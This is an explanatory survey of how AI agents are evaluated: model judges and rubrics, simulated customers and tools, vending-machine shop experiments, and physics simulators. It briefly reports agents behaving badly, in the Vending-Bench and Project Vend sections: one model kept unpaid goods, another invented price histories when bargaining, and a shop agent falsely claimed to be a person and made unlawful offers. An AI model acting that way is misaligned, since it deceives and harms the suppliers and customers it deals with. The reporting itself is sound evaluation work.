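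The judge agreed less well with experts when it graded strong OpenAI models, a bias that matters for rankings but is hidden by the average. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so a judge tested on older models may be less reliable on newer, stronger ones. OpenAI still recommends human experts. It excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably, for example when they involved sounds other than speech.

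GDPval-AA, a separate benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses no human graders. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how GDPval-AA differs from the original GDPval.

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 public tasks | The same 220 |
| What the model's work is compared with | A professional's work | Another model's work |
| Who compares | Professionals in the occupation | One of three AI models |
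| Result | Share of wins and ties against professionals | A rating relative to other models |

A high GDPval-AA rating shows that the judges prefer a model's work to other models' work, but not whether it is as good as a professional's, because the comparison includes no professional's work. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index in version 5.0 but still publishes the ratings.

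*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) combines the two designs by having an AI model compare an agent's work with the professional's. When three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judged the same work, each pair gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the experts' 70.8%, because they count only exact matches and come from different products. They also measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a shared preference for longer reports would raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

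Evaluators try to reduce a judge's favouritism by using several judges. In AA-Briefcase, another test by Artificial Analysis, agents work through business projects that span several simulated weeks. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, take turns comparing the agents' work. This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because an OpenAI model's work still goes to an OpenAI judge in about a third of its comparisons, while work by a model from a company outside the panel never goes to a judge of its own family.

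### A rubric, worked through

Evaluators can grade a product against a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria, often with weights, instead of asking which product is better. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built with open-source maintainers, combines hidden tests with a rubric, according to Artificial Analysis. Failing any of its *blocking* criteria reduces the score to zero, and the other criteria contribute according to their weights.

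An invented rubric of this kind for the shop's gift vouchers might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden tests pass | Blocking | Yes | – |
| A customer can't spend a voucher twice | Blocking | Yes | – |
| The patch reuses the shop's functions for money | 4 | No | 0 |
| The patch includes tests for vouchers | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Names follow the project's style | 2 | Yes | 2 |
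| The documentation explains leftover balances | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The patch scores 6 out of 10, or 60%. If customers could spend a voucher twice, it would score 0. If the rubric's author had given the money functions a weight of 1 and the documentation a weight of 4, the same patch would score 90%.

Two reviewers who disagree about whether a patch is good will probably agree about whether it includes tests. A rubric produces this agreement because its author decides in advance what matters and how much. Reviewers then grade every patch by the same standard, although another author might have chosen a different one.

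The drawback is that nobody judges the patch as a whole. If the agent built vouchers as a second, separate checkout, developers would have to make every later change twice. The patch could meet all six criteria, and a maintainer would still reject it. A patch can also fail a criterion and still be acceptable, for example if the agent ignores the shop's functions for money because it has found a fault in them.

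Broader criteria preserve more of a grader's overall judgment. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned records of developers working with coding agents into tasks. A model judge scores each patch on clarity, design and fit with the project, weighted equally. Each criterion receives 0 for a defect serious enough to block a merge, 1 for acceptable work or 2 for clearly good work. The judge scores each patch three times, and the patch passes if its median total is at least 3 out of 6 and no criterion receives a 0 more than once.

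A patch with totals of 3, 4 and 2 from three trials has a median of 3, which is high enough, but it still fails if two of the trials gave it a 0 for its fit with the project. Taking the median reduces the effect of one erratic score, but not of a preference that the judge shows in every trial.

Lu and colleagues also grade the developer's original patch with the same rubric and discard the task if the patch fails. This removes rubrics too strict for the accepted solution to pass, but it may also remove tasks on which reasonable people differ. If METR had applied the same rule with its human maintainers, it would have discarded about a third of the tasks whose original patches the maintainers reviewed.

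Splitting grading into separate criteria also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 each. Artificial Analysis reports the share of answers that meet every criterion. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of satisfied criteria, and its mistakes were independent, a perfect answer would fail about 12% of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12. At a 3% error rate, it would fail about 33% of the time.

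The judge may also lack the information it needs. In GDP.pdf, it sees the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the document the answer is supposed to be based on. In AA-Briefcase, the judge is instructed not to fail a citation merely because it can't open the source. This is fair to an honest agent, but an invented citation with a plausible title and page number could also pass. AA-Briefcase uses rubrics to check facts and required content. To assess some of the overall quality too, its judges separately compare two submissions on their analysis and presentation.

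### Admitting only work with a checkable product

Another approach is to choose professional tasks that need as little judgment as possible to grade. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark released in June 2026 that covers 55 fields of computer-based work. More than 250 experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks that run on virtual computers.

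A proposal had to match real practice, involve a whole piece of work and have a checkable result. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small a task. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race was acceptable, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out and match the colours. "Design an RPG game with monsters" was unacceptable because nothing defines a correct result. In the acceptable version, the agent had to reproduce an existing role-playing game. A program can then give the copy and the original the same inputs and compare their maps, characters and events.

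Most tasks use a pass-or-fail check followed by a score. For instructions that guide a cutting machine, the grader might first check whether the tool collides with anything and, if it does, give a score of 0. Otherwise, the grader measures how far the finished surface departs from the reference. Sun and colleagues rejected any task that could be graded only by asking a model whether the result looked right. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video clips, use a model judge, but it answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program adds up the answers.

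GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's harness Codex had the best overall result in the study, fully solving 24% of the 152 public tasks. The benchmark groups these tasks into three partly overlapping levels.

| Level | Tasks | Fully solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The average score includes partial credit, but how useful partly correct work is depends on the job. Half of a correct spreadsheet may save an accountant time, but a machine part with only half of its holes in the right place has to be scrapped.

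The researchers attributed about three quarters of the failures of another agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents also tended to write their own scripts instead of using the graphical software that professionals use. The graders allow this because they examine the product, not the method. This is fairer to unusual solutions, but it makes a good score weaker evidence that the agent can use a profession's tools.

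The rule that products must be checkable changes the tasks as well as the grading. A client is more likely to want a new game than an exact copy of an old one. To copy a game, an agent has to understand software and follow a detailed reference, but it does not have to decide what would be fun. The rule also excludes much of a lawyer's work in advising a client whether to settle, or a manager's in deciding which project to cancel, because several answers may be defensible and the consequences may take years to appear. Sun and colleagues hope that success on their benchmark would show that agents are ready for real industrial use. Success would be good evidence of readiness for the parts of a profession that end in a product with a known reference, but much weaker evidence for the rest.

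GDPval can include more open-ended tasks because its experts compare finished work without a fixed reference. But it leaves out tasks that depend on conversations, personal data or unwritten knowledge of a workplace, and its requests are unusually complete. When OpenAI shortened them to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

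### Cost, agreement and repeatability

The graders differ in what they cost, how well they agree with people and whether they give the same work the same score twice.

| Grader | Cost | Agreement | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Low once written | Scores 24 points above METR's adjusted merge rates | High |
| Maintainers (METR) | Hourly pay for scarce specialists | Accepted 68% of patches that projects had once merged | Limited |
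| Professionals comparing products (GDPval) | About 109 minutes and $86 for a first review | 70.8% with one another | Limited for one verdict, better for averages |
| Model judge comparing products (GDPval) | Lower than for experts | 65.7% with experts | Verdicts can vary |
| Model judge with a rubric (Lu and colleagues) | Three gradings per patch | Developers endorsed over 94% of the rubrics they audited | Improved by taking the median |
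| Programs with a reference product (Sun and colleagues) | High to build, low to repeat | Depends on the reference and the permitted error | High |

The cost of expert grading is also a cost of using AI at work, since someone has to check the result. The public GDPval tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's product took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for an expert who tries a model once and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the share of results that the expert accepts, the expected time is

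*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and experts preferred its work 39% of the time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. The model worked about 90 times as fast as the professional, but the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the process was slower than working without AI. The estimate is harsh in assuming that the expert starts over after rejecting a result, since about half of GPT-5's losing products were usable.

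A cheap model judge is most useful when a developer wants to compare many versions of one model, because any bias affects all the versions in much the same way. It is riskier for comparing models from different companies. Evaluators can limit the risk by having experts grade a sample of the same work. The sample has to include work from each company's strongest models, because a judge can agree with people on average and still misgrade the work of those models.

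## Simulated customers, tools and workplaces

An agent that handles returns for a shop has to question customers, look up orders and issue refunds. Evaluators can't safely test this agent on a real shop's customers and money, so they build a copy of the shop and usually have an AI model play the customer.

### Copying the software

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, provides copies of eleven popular websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail. The real sites make poor test environments because their contents change from day to day, evaluators can't make an item sell out, and an agent's mistakes can cost money. In the copies, the prices, stock and date stay the same for every agent. Evaluators can add delays or errors, and can erase an agent's changes by opening a special URL.

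In one task, the agent must rebook the last well-rated place where the user stayed in London and remind the landlord of that stay. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program compares the site's stored data from before and after the attempt and checks that every required change is there. The agent can make these changes in any way. If the task is to provide information, a model grades the written answer against a rubric.

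The copies leave out some obstacles. The agent is already logged in and never has to solve a CAPTCHA.

### One return, from request to database check

τ-bench adds a customer. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, reproduce conversations from one of the shop tasks. An AI model plays a customer called Daiki Johnson, following private instructions about what he wants. The agent can't see these instructions. It has the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's database.

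GPT-4o plays a customer named Johnson, who asks to return an air purifier that doesn't work well. The agent asks for his name, postcode and order number. He gives the first two but can't remember the order number, so the agent uses its tools to find his order. Company rules might require the customer's explicit agreement before any change. Johnson confirms that he wants to return only the air purifier and to be refunded through PayPal. The agent then calls the tool that records a return.

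Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one the task's author expected. This simplified version includes an invented second item:

| Record | Before | Required | An agent that returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air purifier | Delivered | Return requested | Return requested |
| Desk lamp | Delivered | Delivered | Return requested |
| Refund method | None | PayPal | PayPal |

The agent in the last column fails because of the lamp. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, and a program searches the agent's messages for them.

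This check takes few resources to run and is repeatable, but it allows only one correct ending, so the customer's instructions have to rule out all the others. According to *Anchor*, *τ²-bench*, the successor to τ-bench, acknowledges that the original relied on carefully written instructions to leave a single solvable path. Real customers are often less definite. The check can also be too lenient, since an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

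### Keeping the request, the data and the grader consistent

The builder of such a task has to supply a request, the starting data, a correct solution and a grader. The work grows quickly when the environment is a whole company, as in TheAgentCompany, whose 175 tasks took 3,000 person-hours. The parts can also contradict one another. For example, if the request is to use the cheapest supplier and someone later changes a price in the database, the grader may still count the old supplier as correct.

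*Anchor* calls this problem *artifact drift* and tries to prevent it by generating all four parts from one specification. An expert describes a business process, and an engineer turns this into decisions, rules and a goal, such as spending as little as possible. A solver program then looks for the best solution. If it finds one, other programs write the request, fill the database, record the solution and produce the grader.

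This method also allows several correct outcomes. In one example, two customers each order 10 units of a product, the warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent can buy the missing 15 units from either supplier and give the stock to either customer. The grader accepts any of these outcomes because it checks the rules and the total cost.

The resulting benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in Odoo, a widely used program for managing orders, stock and manufacturing. Experts spent about 40 hours on interviews and reviews. This is far less time than TheAgentCompany needed, but the figure leaves out the engineers' time, and the 300 tasks are variations on 29 patterns. As a check, the researchers submitted the solver's solution to every task. These solutions always received full marks, and doing nothing always received zero. Agents followed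 all the rules in 25.9% of attempts and found a best solution in 17.4%.

If the expert misstates a rule, the same mistake will appear in the request, the solution and the grader. These will still be consistent with each other, so the solver's solution will get full marks. The method is also limited to work that has explicit rules and a measurable goal. It discarded 457 possible tasks because the solver ran out of time, and some of these may have been among the hardest solvable ones.

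### Replacing the simulated customer with people

A *simulated user* is an AI model instructed to play the customer. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) reports that in τ-bench the model is instructed to reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and end the conversation only when its goal is met. The customer can therefore be vague, but can't lose interest and leave before then.

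Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 AI models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. People wrote much less, and about 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15%. One message from the person playing a customer named Daiki Johnson was just "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the return took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer.

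People were also less accommodating than GPT-4o. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant repeatedly said so. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and let the agent add bags to the wrong booking.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions, so a lower score does not prove that a simulated customer is more realistic.

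Telling a model to behave more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini received a new prompt with instructions to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

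The score also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer model.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent scored almost 9 points higher when Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the role, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

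The team also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 tasks. They chose tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time on average with GPT-4o as the customer. With American participants it succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but the rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A single simulated customer can't reveal such differences. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

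Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent failed these tasks in all five simulated runs but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. Chance may explain part of this, because an agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% probability of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Chance doesn't readily explain the opposite result on moderately difficult tasks, where success fell from 60% in simulation to 39% with people, although each difficulty level had only three tasks.

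### Whose mistake was it?

People playing a role also differ from real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. If a participant forgets to mention one of the items in her instructions, the database check fails an agent that did everything she asked. A real customer who doesn't mention an item may want to keep it. The success rates with people in these studies may therefore be lower than the same agent would achieve in a real shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used an AI model to screen out conversations in which participants had played the role badly, so this problem probably affects their figures less.

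Participants' judgments of whether the agent had succeeded often differed from the result of the database check. They called the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Neither measure is the ground truth for good service, because a customer may be pleased with a refund that the company's rules forbid, and the database doesn't show whether the agent was tiresome to deal with.

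Each team tested only one agent with people, so their results show that an agent's score depends on the customer, but they don't show whether a different customer would change how agents rank. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend first comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller sample of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

### Customers who can walk away

Chen avoided role-play by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At up to three points in a conversation, a model received the conversation so far and a customer profile, and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

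Across 374 conversations, the simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps too close to a purchase for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps too close for those who did not. The non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, but in only 13.5% of the messages the model wrote for them. The simulated non-buyers also weighed up the offer almost twice as often as the real ones did. A sales agent tested on such customers would look more persuasive than it is.

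Chen then added an instruction allowing the model to be impatient or uninterested. This cut the average error to about a fifth but barely reduced the difference between buyers and non-buyers, and Chen concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. However, the model had no information about who would eventually buy. If half of all customers lose interest after the same conversation and half go on to pay, a simulator that simulates a loss of interest half the time is right on average, but its responses will look too keen beside the customers who left and too reluctant beside those who paid. Even an ideal simulator would therefore show some difference between the groups, and the new prompt may have helped more than Chen's main measure suggests.

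Evaluators also need to detect unsuitable simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping early or approving broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected five or six of the faults. None detected a user who favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranks. The combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal ones. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team designed them after seeing what the older ones had missed, so faults chosen by someone else would be a stronger test.

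### Tools that a language model makes up

The customer in τ-bench is simulated, but the database is ordinary software that changes only when a tool changes it. Evaluators can also have a language model imitate the tools. ToolEmu did this in 2023 to look for dangerous agent behaviour without risking real harm. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls such imitations *text world models*. They predict the web page, command output or reply that would follow an action in a given situation. An evaluator can describe a bank's payment system in a few paragraphs and test an agent on it the same day, without programming the system.

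The imitation can be wrong in ways that ordinary software is not. When the agent tries to return the air purifier, the model might answer that the return period has expired, although the shop has no such limit. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), *EnvSimBench* (2026) documents such errors, in which the model invents a rule violation and blocks an action that the real environment would have accepted. The agent then fails through no fault of its own. The model might also confirm the refund and, twenty steps later, describe the purifier as still delivered. Such errors accumulate in long tasks. If each reply were correct 99% of the time and errors were independent, only about 61% of 50-step tasks would be free of them (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

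Researchers measure the accuracy of an imitation by comparing its predictions with what real software returned, as in the benchmark released with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). *EnvSimBench* scores the reply separately from the change in the underlying data, because a model can write a convincing confirmation and still get the stock count wrong. *From Word to World* (2025) also tests whether the imitation stays consistent over many steps and whether agents benefit from it. The benefit depended on the environment's complexity and on how much of the possible behaviour the model's training had covered.

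All these comparisons need a reliable record of what the real system does. Evaluators can therefore measure a simulation's accuracy best where they already have the real software and least need to imitate it. *EnvSimBench* cautions that its results may not carry over to environments with unwritten rules or no real system to compare with.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The company Andon Labs has tested agents as shopkeepers in simulation and in real offices. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Some models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered.

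In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines to make the simulation less tidy, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published in September 2026, gives these average balances, rounded to the nearest $100:

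| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

A bank balance is an objective score, but it doesn't fully measure how well a model runs a business. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers. A real supplier might have stopped delivering or sued. The averages also come from only five or six runs per model, with margins of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 for the models on the leaderboard.

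For Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The customers were employees spending real money, but Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders himself.

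Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools and stricter procedures. The shop rarely had a losing week, but customers found new weaknesses. The agent was willing to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. It offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the shop's AI manager, and announced that an employee was now the chief executive.

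| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Simulated | Employees, later also journalists |
| Result | Average balance over repeated runs | Profit of shops whose model and tools kept changing |
| Reported failures | Forgotten orders, long digressions, overpaying or deceiving suppliers | Giveaways under pressure, unlawful offers, belief in false claims by customers |

The failures in the last cell appeared only with real customers. Most began with a customer's joke or trick, and a designer could have included onion contracts in a simulation only by thinking of them in advance. It is less clear that real customers caused the invented payment account and the blue blazer, since agents in the simulation had also lost track of their situation.

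The real shop was also atypical. Anthropic's employees tried to make the agent misbehave from the start, which most shoppers would not do. They later grew tired of asking for discounts, so part of the improvement in the second phase may have come from easier customers. When Wall Street Journal reporters were the customers, their shop started with $1,000 and went broke after the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

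The real shops in these reports used models from 2025, so their results can't show whether the top-scoring models in the 2026 simulation would resist the same customers. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs also had AI models start their own businesses and sell to the public. Eight of the listed businesses had made zero to four sales each, and all eight had lost money. Starting a business is harder than running a vending machine, and the agents in this test also had to find their own customers.

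## Physics engines: robots, experiments and engineering in simulation

Unlike customer behavior, the motion of objects follows well-known laws. A *physics engine* is a program that uses these laws to compute how simulated objects move. Evaluators use physics engines to test the programs that control robots. They also use simulated physics to test whether language models can discover a law by experiment or design a machine that works.

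### One step of a physics engine

A physics engine divides time into short steps. It begins each step with the *state*, which is the position, orientation and velocity of every object. It adds up the forces on each object, such as gravity and the pull of motors. It then looks for objects that touch or overlap and works out the contact forces between them, including friction. It uses all these forces to update the velocities, and the velocities to update the positions, before starting the next step.

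Suppose a ball is at rest one metre above the floor and each step lasts 2 milliseconds. In the first step, gravity adds 9.81 × 0.002 ≈ 0.02 metres per second to the ball's speed, so it falls about 0.04 millimetres. After roughly 225 steps it reaches the floor, and the engine applies an upward force. The height of the bounce depends on numbers that someone chose for the two surfaces.

Engines also simplify shapes and materials. *LMBuild* (2026), a test of structures designed by language models, gives every part the density of water. For collisions, it replaces each rigid body with its convex hull, the shape of a film stretched tightly around it. This speeds up the calculation and treats every design alike, but it also fills in hollows, so a cup simulated this way couldn't hold anything.

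### Success rules for simulated robots

A robot's *policy* is the program, usually a neural network, that chooses its movements from camera images and an instruction. In a simulated test, the physics engine simulates each movement and the simulator draws new images for the policy. This cycle repeats until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

*X2Real* (2026), a benchmark from the company X Square Robot, has 44 such tasks. The policy receives only what a robot could observe, while the grader uses the simulator's record of where everything is. A grading rule can check, for example, whether a mug is near its container. Longer tasks are divided into subtasks with their own rules, so the grader can give partial credit. The task of putting fruit in a microwave has five subtasks.

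The grader's measurements are exact, but someone still has to define success. A rule that accepts any mug within five centimetres of the centre of a tray would pass a mug that is upside down or still held by the robot.

In simulation, evaluators can restore the same starting state for every policy, which is almost impossible with real objects. But a policy can memorise a scene that never changes. *X2Real* therefore varies the objects, lighting, layout and instructions, and takes its training examples from a separate setting. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

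A low score could also mean that the simulated robot is awkward to control. *RoboDojo* (2026), which compares 30 policies, had three people operate the simulated robots through virtual-reality equipment under the same rules and time limits as the policies. Each person had over 1,000 hours of practice, so their results are a high standard to compare the policies against.

### Discovering a law by experiment

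Simulated physics also lets evaluators change the laws of nature, so that a language model can't answer from memory. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) alters 12 known laws to make 108 new ones. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so doubling the distance would divide the force by eight instead of four. The model chooses the masses and the distance, receives the resulting force and repeats this until it can propose a formula. In harder versions, it sees only the motion that the force produces and has to infer the formula from that. Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. The program only evaluates equations and doesn't simulate the contacts between objects that complicate robot simulations.

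An answer is correct if its formula has the same form as the hidden law, even if the constants differ. A model judge makes this comparison and agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 11 models tested, at 75.9% overall, but it scored only 40.3% on the hardest laws in the most complicated settings.

The measurements in these tasks contained no errors. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny random error, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12% to 16%. Larger errors reduced accuracy further, but the model's formulas predicted the data about as well as before, so many of the formulas were evidently good approximations with the wrong form. Real instruments always have some error, so the main scores probably overstate how well the models would do in a laboratory.

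Another test, *PhysGym* (2025), controls how much background knowledge the model receives. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) limits how many experiments the model can run. It grades the model's predictions of new motions separately from its explanation, which it scores using a rubric written by people.

In all of these tests, the task makes clear that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*. They built 15 rooms of balls and boxes in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and altered one law in 14 of them. In one room, heavier objects fell more slowly. They told the model only to explore freely and report what it learned. It could push, throw and hold objects, and build instruments such as a pendulum.

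In another room, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back at the next collision. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. Flipping would have turned both blue, but both stayed red, so the balls were exchanging colours.

A report counts as a discovery if it states the whole law correctly and the experiments support all its claims. Astra's reports met this standard in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and none of the 11 other models produced a report that did. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from the same company as Astra, judged the reports without human review. Opus also explored for about twice as many turns as Astra, so its reports may have contained more claims that could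 fail the check. The difference between the two models is therefore less certain than their scores suggest.

The fifteenth room had ordinary physics, to test whether models would report discoveries that weren't there. The judge rejected 36.1% of reports on this room for false or unsupported claims. One model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

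### Designing something that has to work

A physics engine can also test a design by simulating it. *BuildArena* (2025) and *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) have language models build structures and vehicles in Besiege, a construction game with simulated physics. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) gives agents vague requests covering 46 families of mechanisms, and the agents must produce designs that work in simulation.

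Such requests can specify less about the solution than coding tasks with hidden tests, because an evaluator can test a bridge of any design by driving a simulated lorry across it. The physics engine then has to simulate accurately designs that nobody has built. *LMBuild* presents its pass marks only as a consistent way to compare systems, not as claims about how the structures would behave in reality.

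*RoboBuilder* (2026) checked its simulated results by building the robots. Its agents design a small robot from a stock of real parts and write a program to drive it across a course. The researchers first used a simulator based on public data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears came out of mesh and loads shifted.

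### The sim-to-real gap

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between results in a simulator and results in the world it imitates. Contact and friction are one source. Suppose a robot pushes a cup and lets go when the cup is moving at 1 metre per second. The cup slides a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed at release, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator uses *μ* = 0.5, the cup stops after about 10 centimetres. If the real table is smoother and *μ* is 0.25, it slides about 20 centimetres and may fall off the edge.

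Soft materials are even harder to simulate because an object like a towel can bend anywhere and touch itself in many places. Many tests leave them out. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common robot test setups. SIMPLER uses mostly rigid objects because physics engines handle them reasonably well.

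A simulator can model motion accurately and still produce unrealistic camera images. One policy in SIMPLER never succeeded with the simulated arm's original surface, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after the researchers matched the arm's colours to those of the real arm. Policies in *RoboLab* (2026) were very sensitive to small shifts of the robot's wrist camera.

The last source of mismatch between simulation and reality is timing and control. A simulator can pause while the policy calculates its next movement, but a real ball keeps rolling. Real motors also take time to respond. When Li and colleagues gave the simulated arm the real controller's settings, it strayed from the recorded path and missed a can that the real arm had picked up. They then searched for settings that reproduced the recorded movements.

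Exact grading does not reveal these errors. If the success rule requires the cup to stop between 8 and 12 centimetres away, the simulated cup passes every time and the grader records its position correctly, but the robot would still fail on the smoother table. Running the test 1,000 times gives a more precise estimate of the policy's success rate in the simulator, but no information about the table.

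Real measurements can reduce the gap between simulation and reality. In *RoboBuilder*, Claude Opus 5.5 requested measurements and adjusted the simulator until it matched videos of real runs. On the first two levels of difficulty, 73% of the robots that passed in this simulator also crossed the real course, and 93% did so after agents redesigned them in response to their failures. These figures exclude robots that failed in simulation but would have crossed the real course.

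### Measuring a simulator against reality

Li and colleagues validated SIMPLER by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots. A developer mainly wants to know which policy is better, so a simulator is useful if the policies that do better in it also do better in reality. The validation therefore didn't require the success rates to match.

They used two measures. The *Pearson correlation*, written *r* but unrelated to the false-reject rate earlier, shows how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. If policy *i* scores *Rᵢ* in reality and *Sᵢ* in simulation, and *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages, then

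*r* = Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² × Σ(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)²].

The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the evaluator finds every other policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference in real scores among those pairs. A policy with no such pair gets 0. The MMRV is the average over all policies, so lower is better.

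Here are four invented policies and two invented simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| **Average** | 50% | 30% | 30% |

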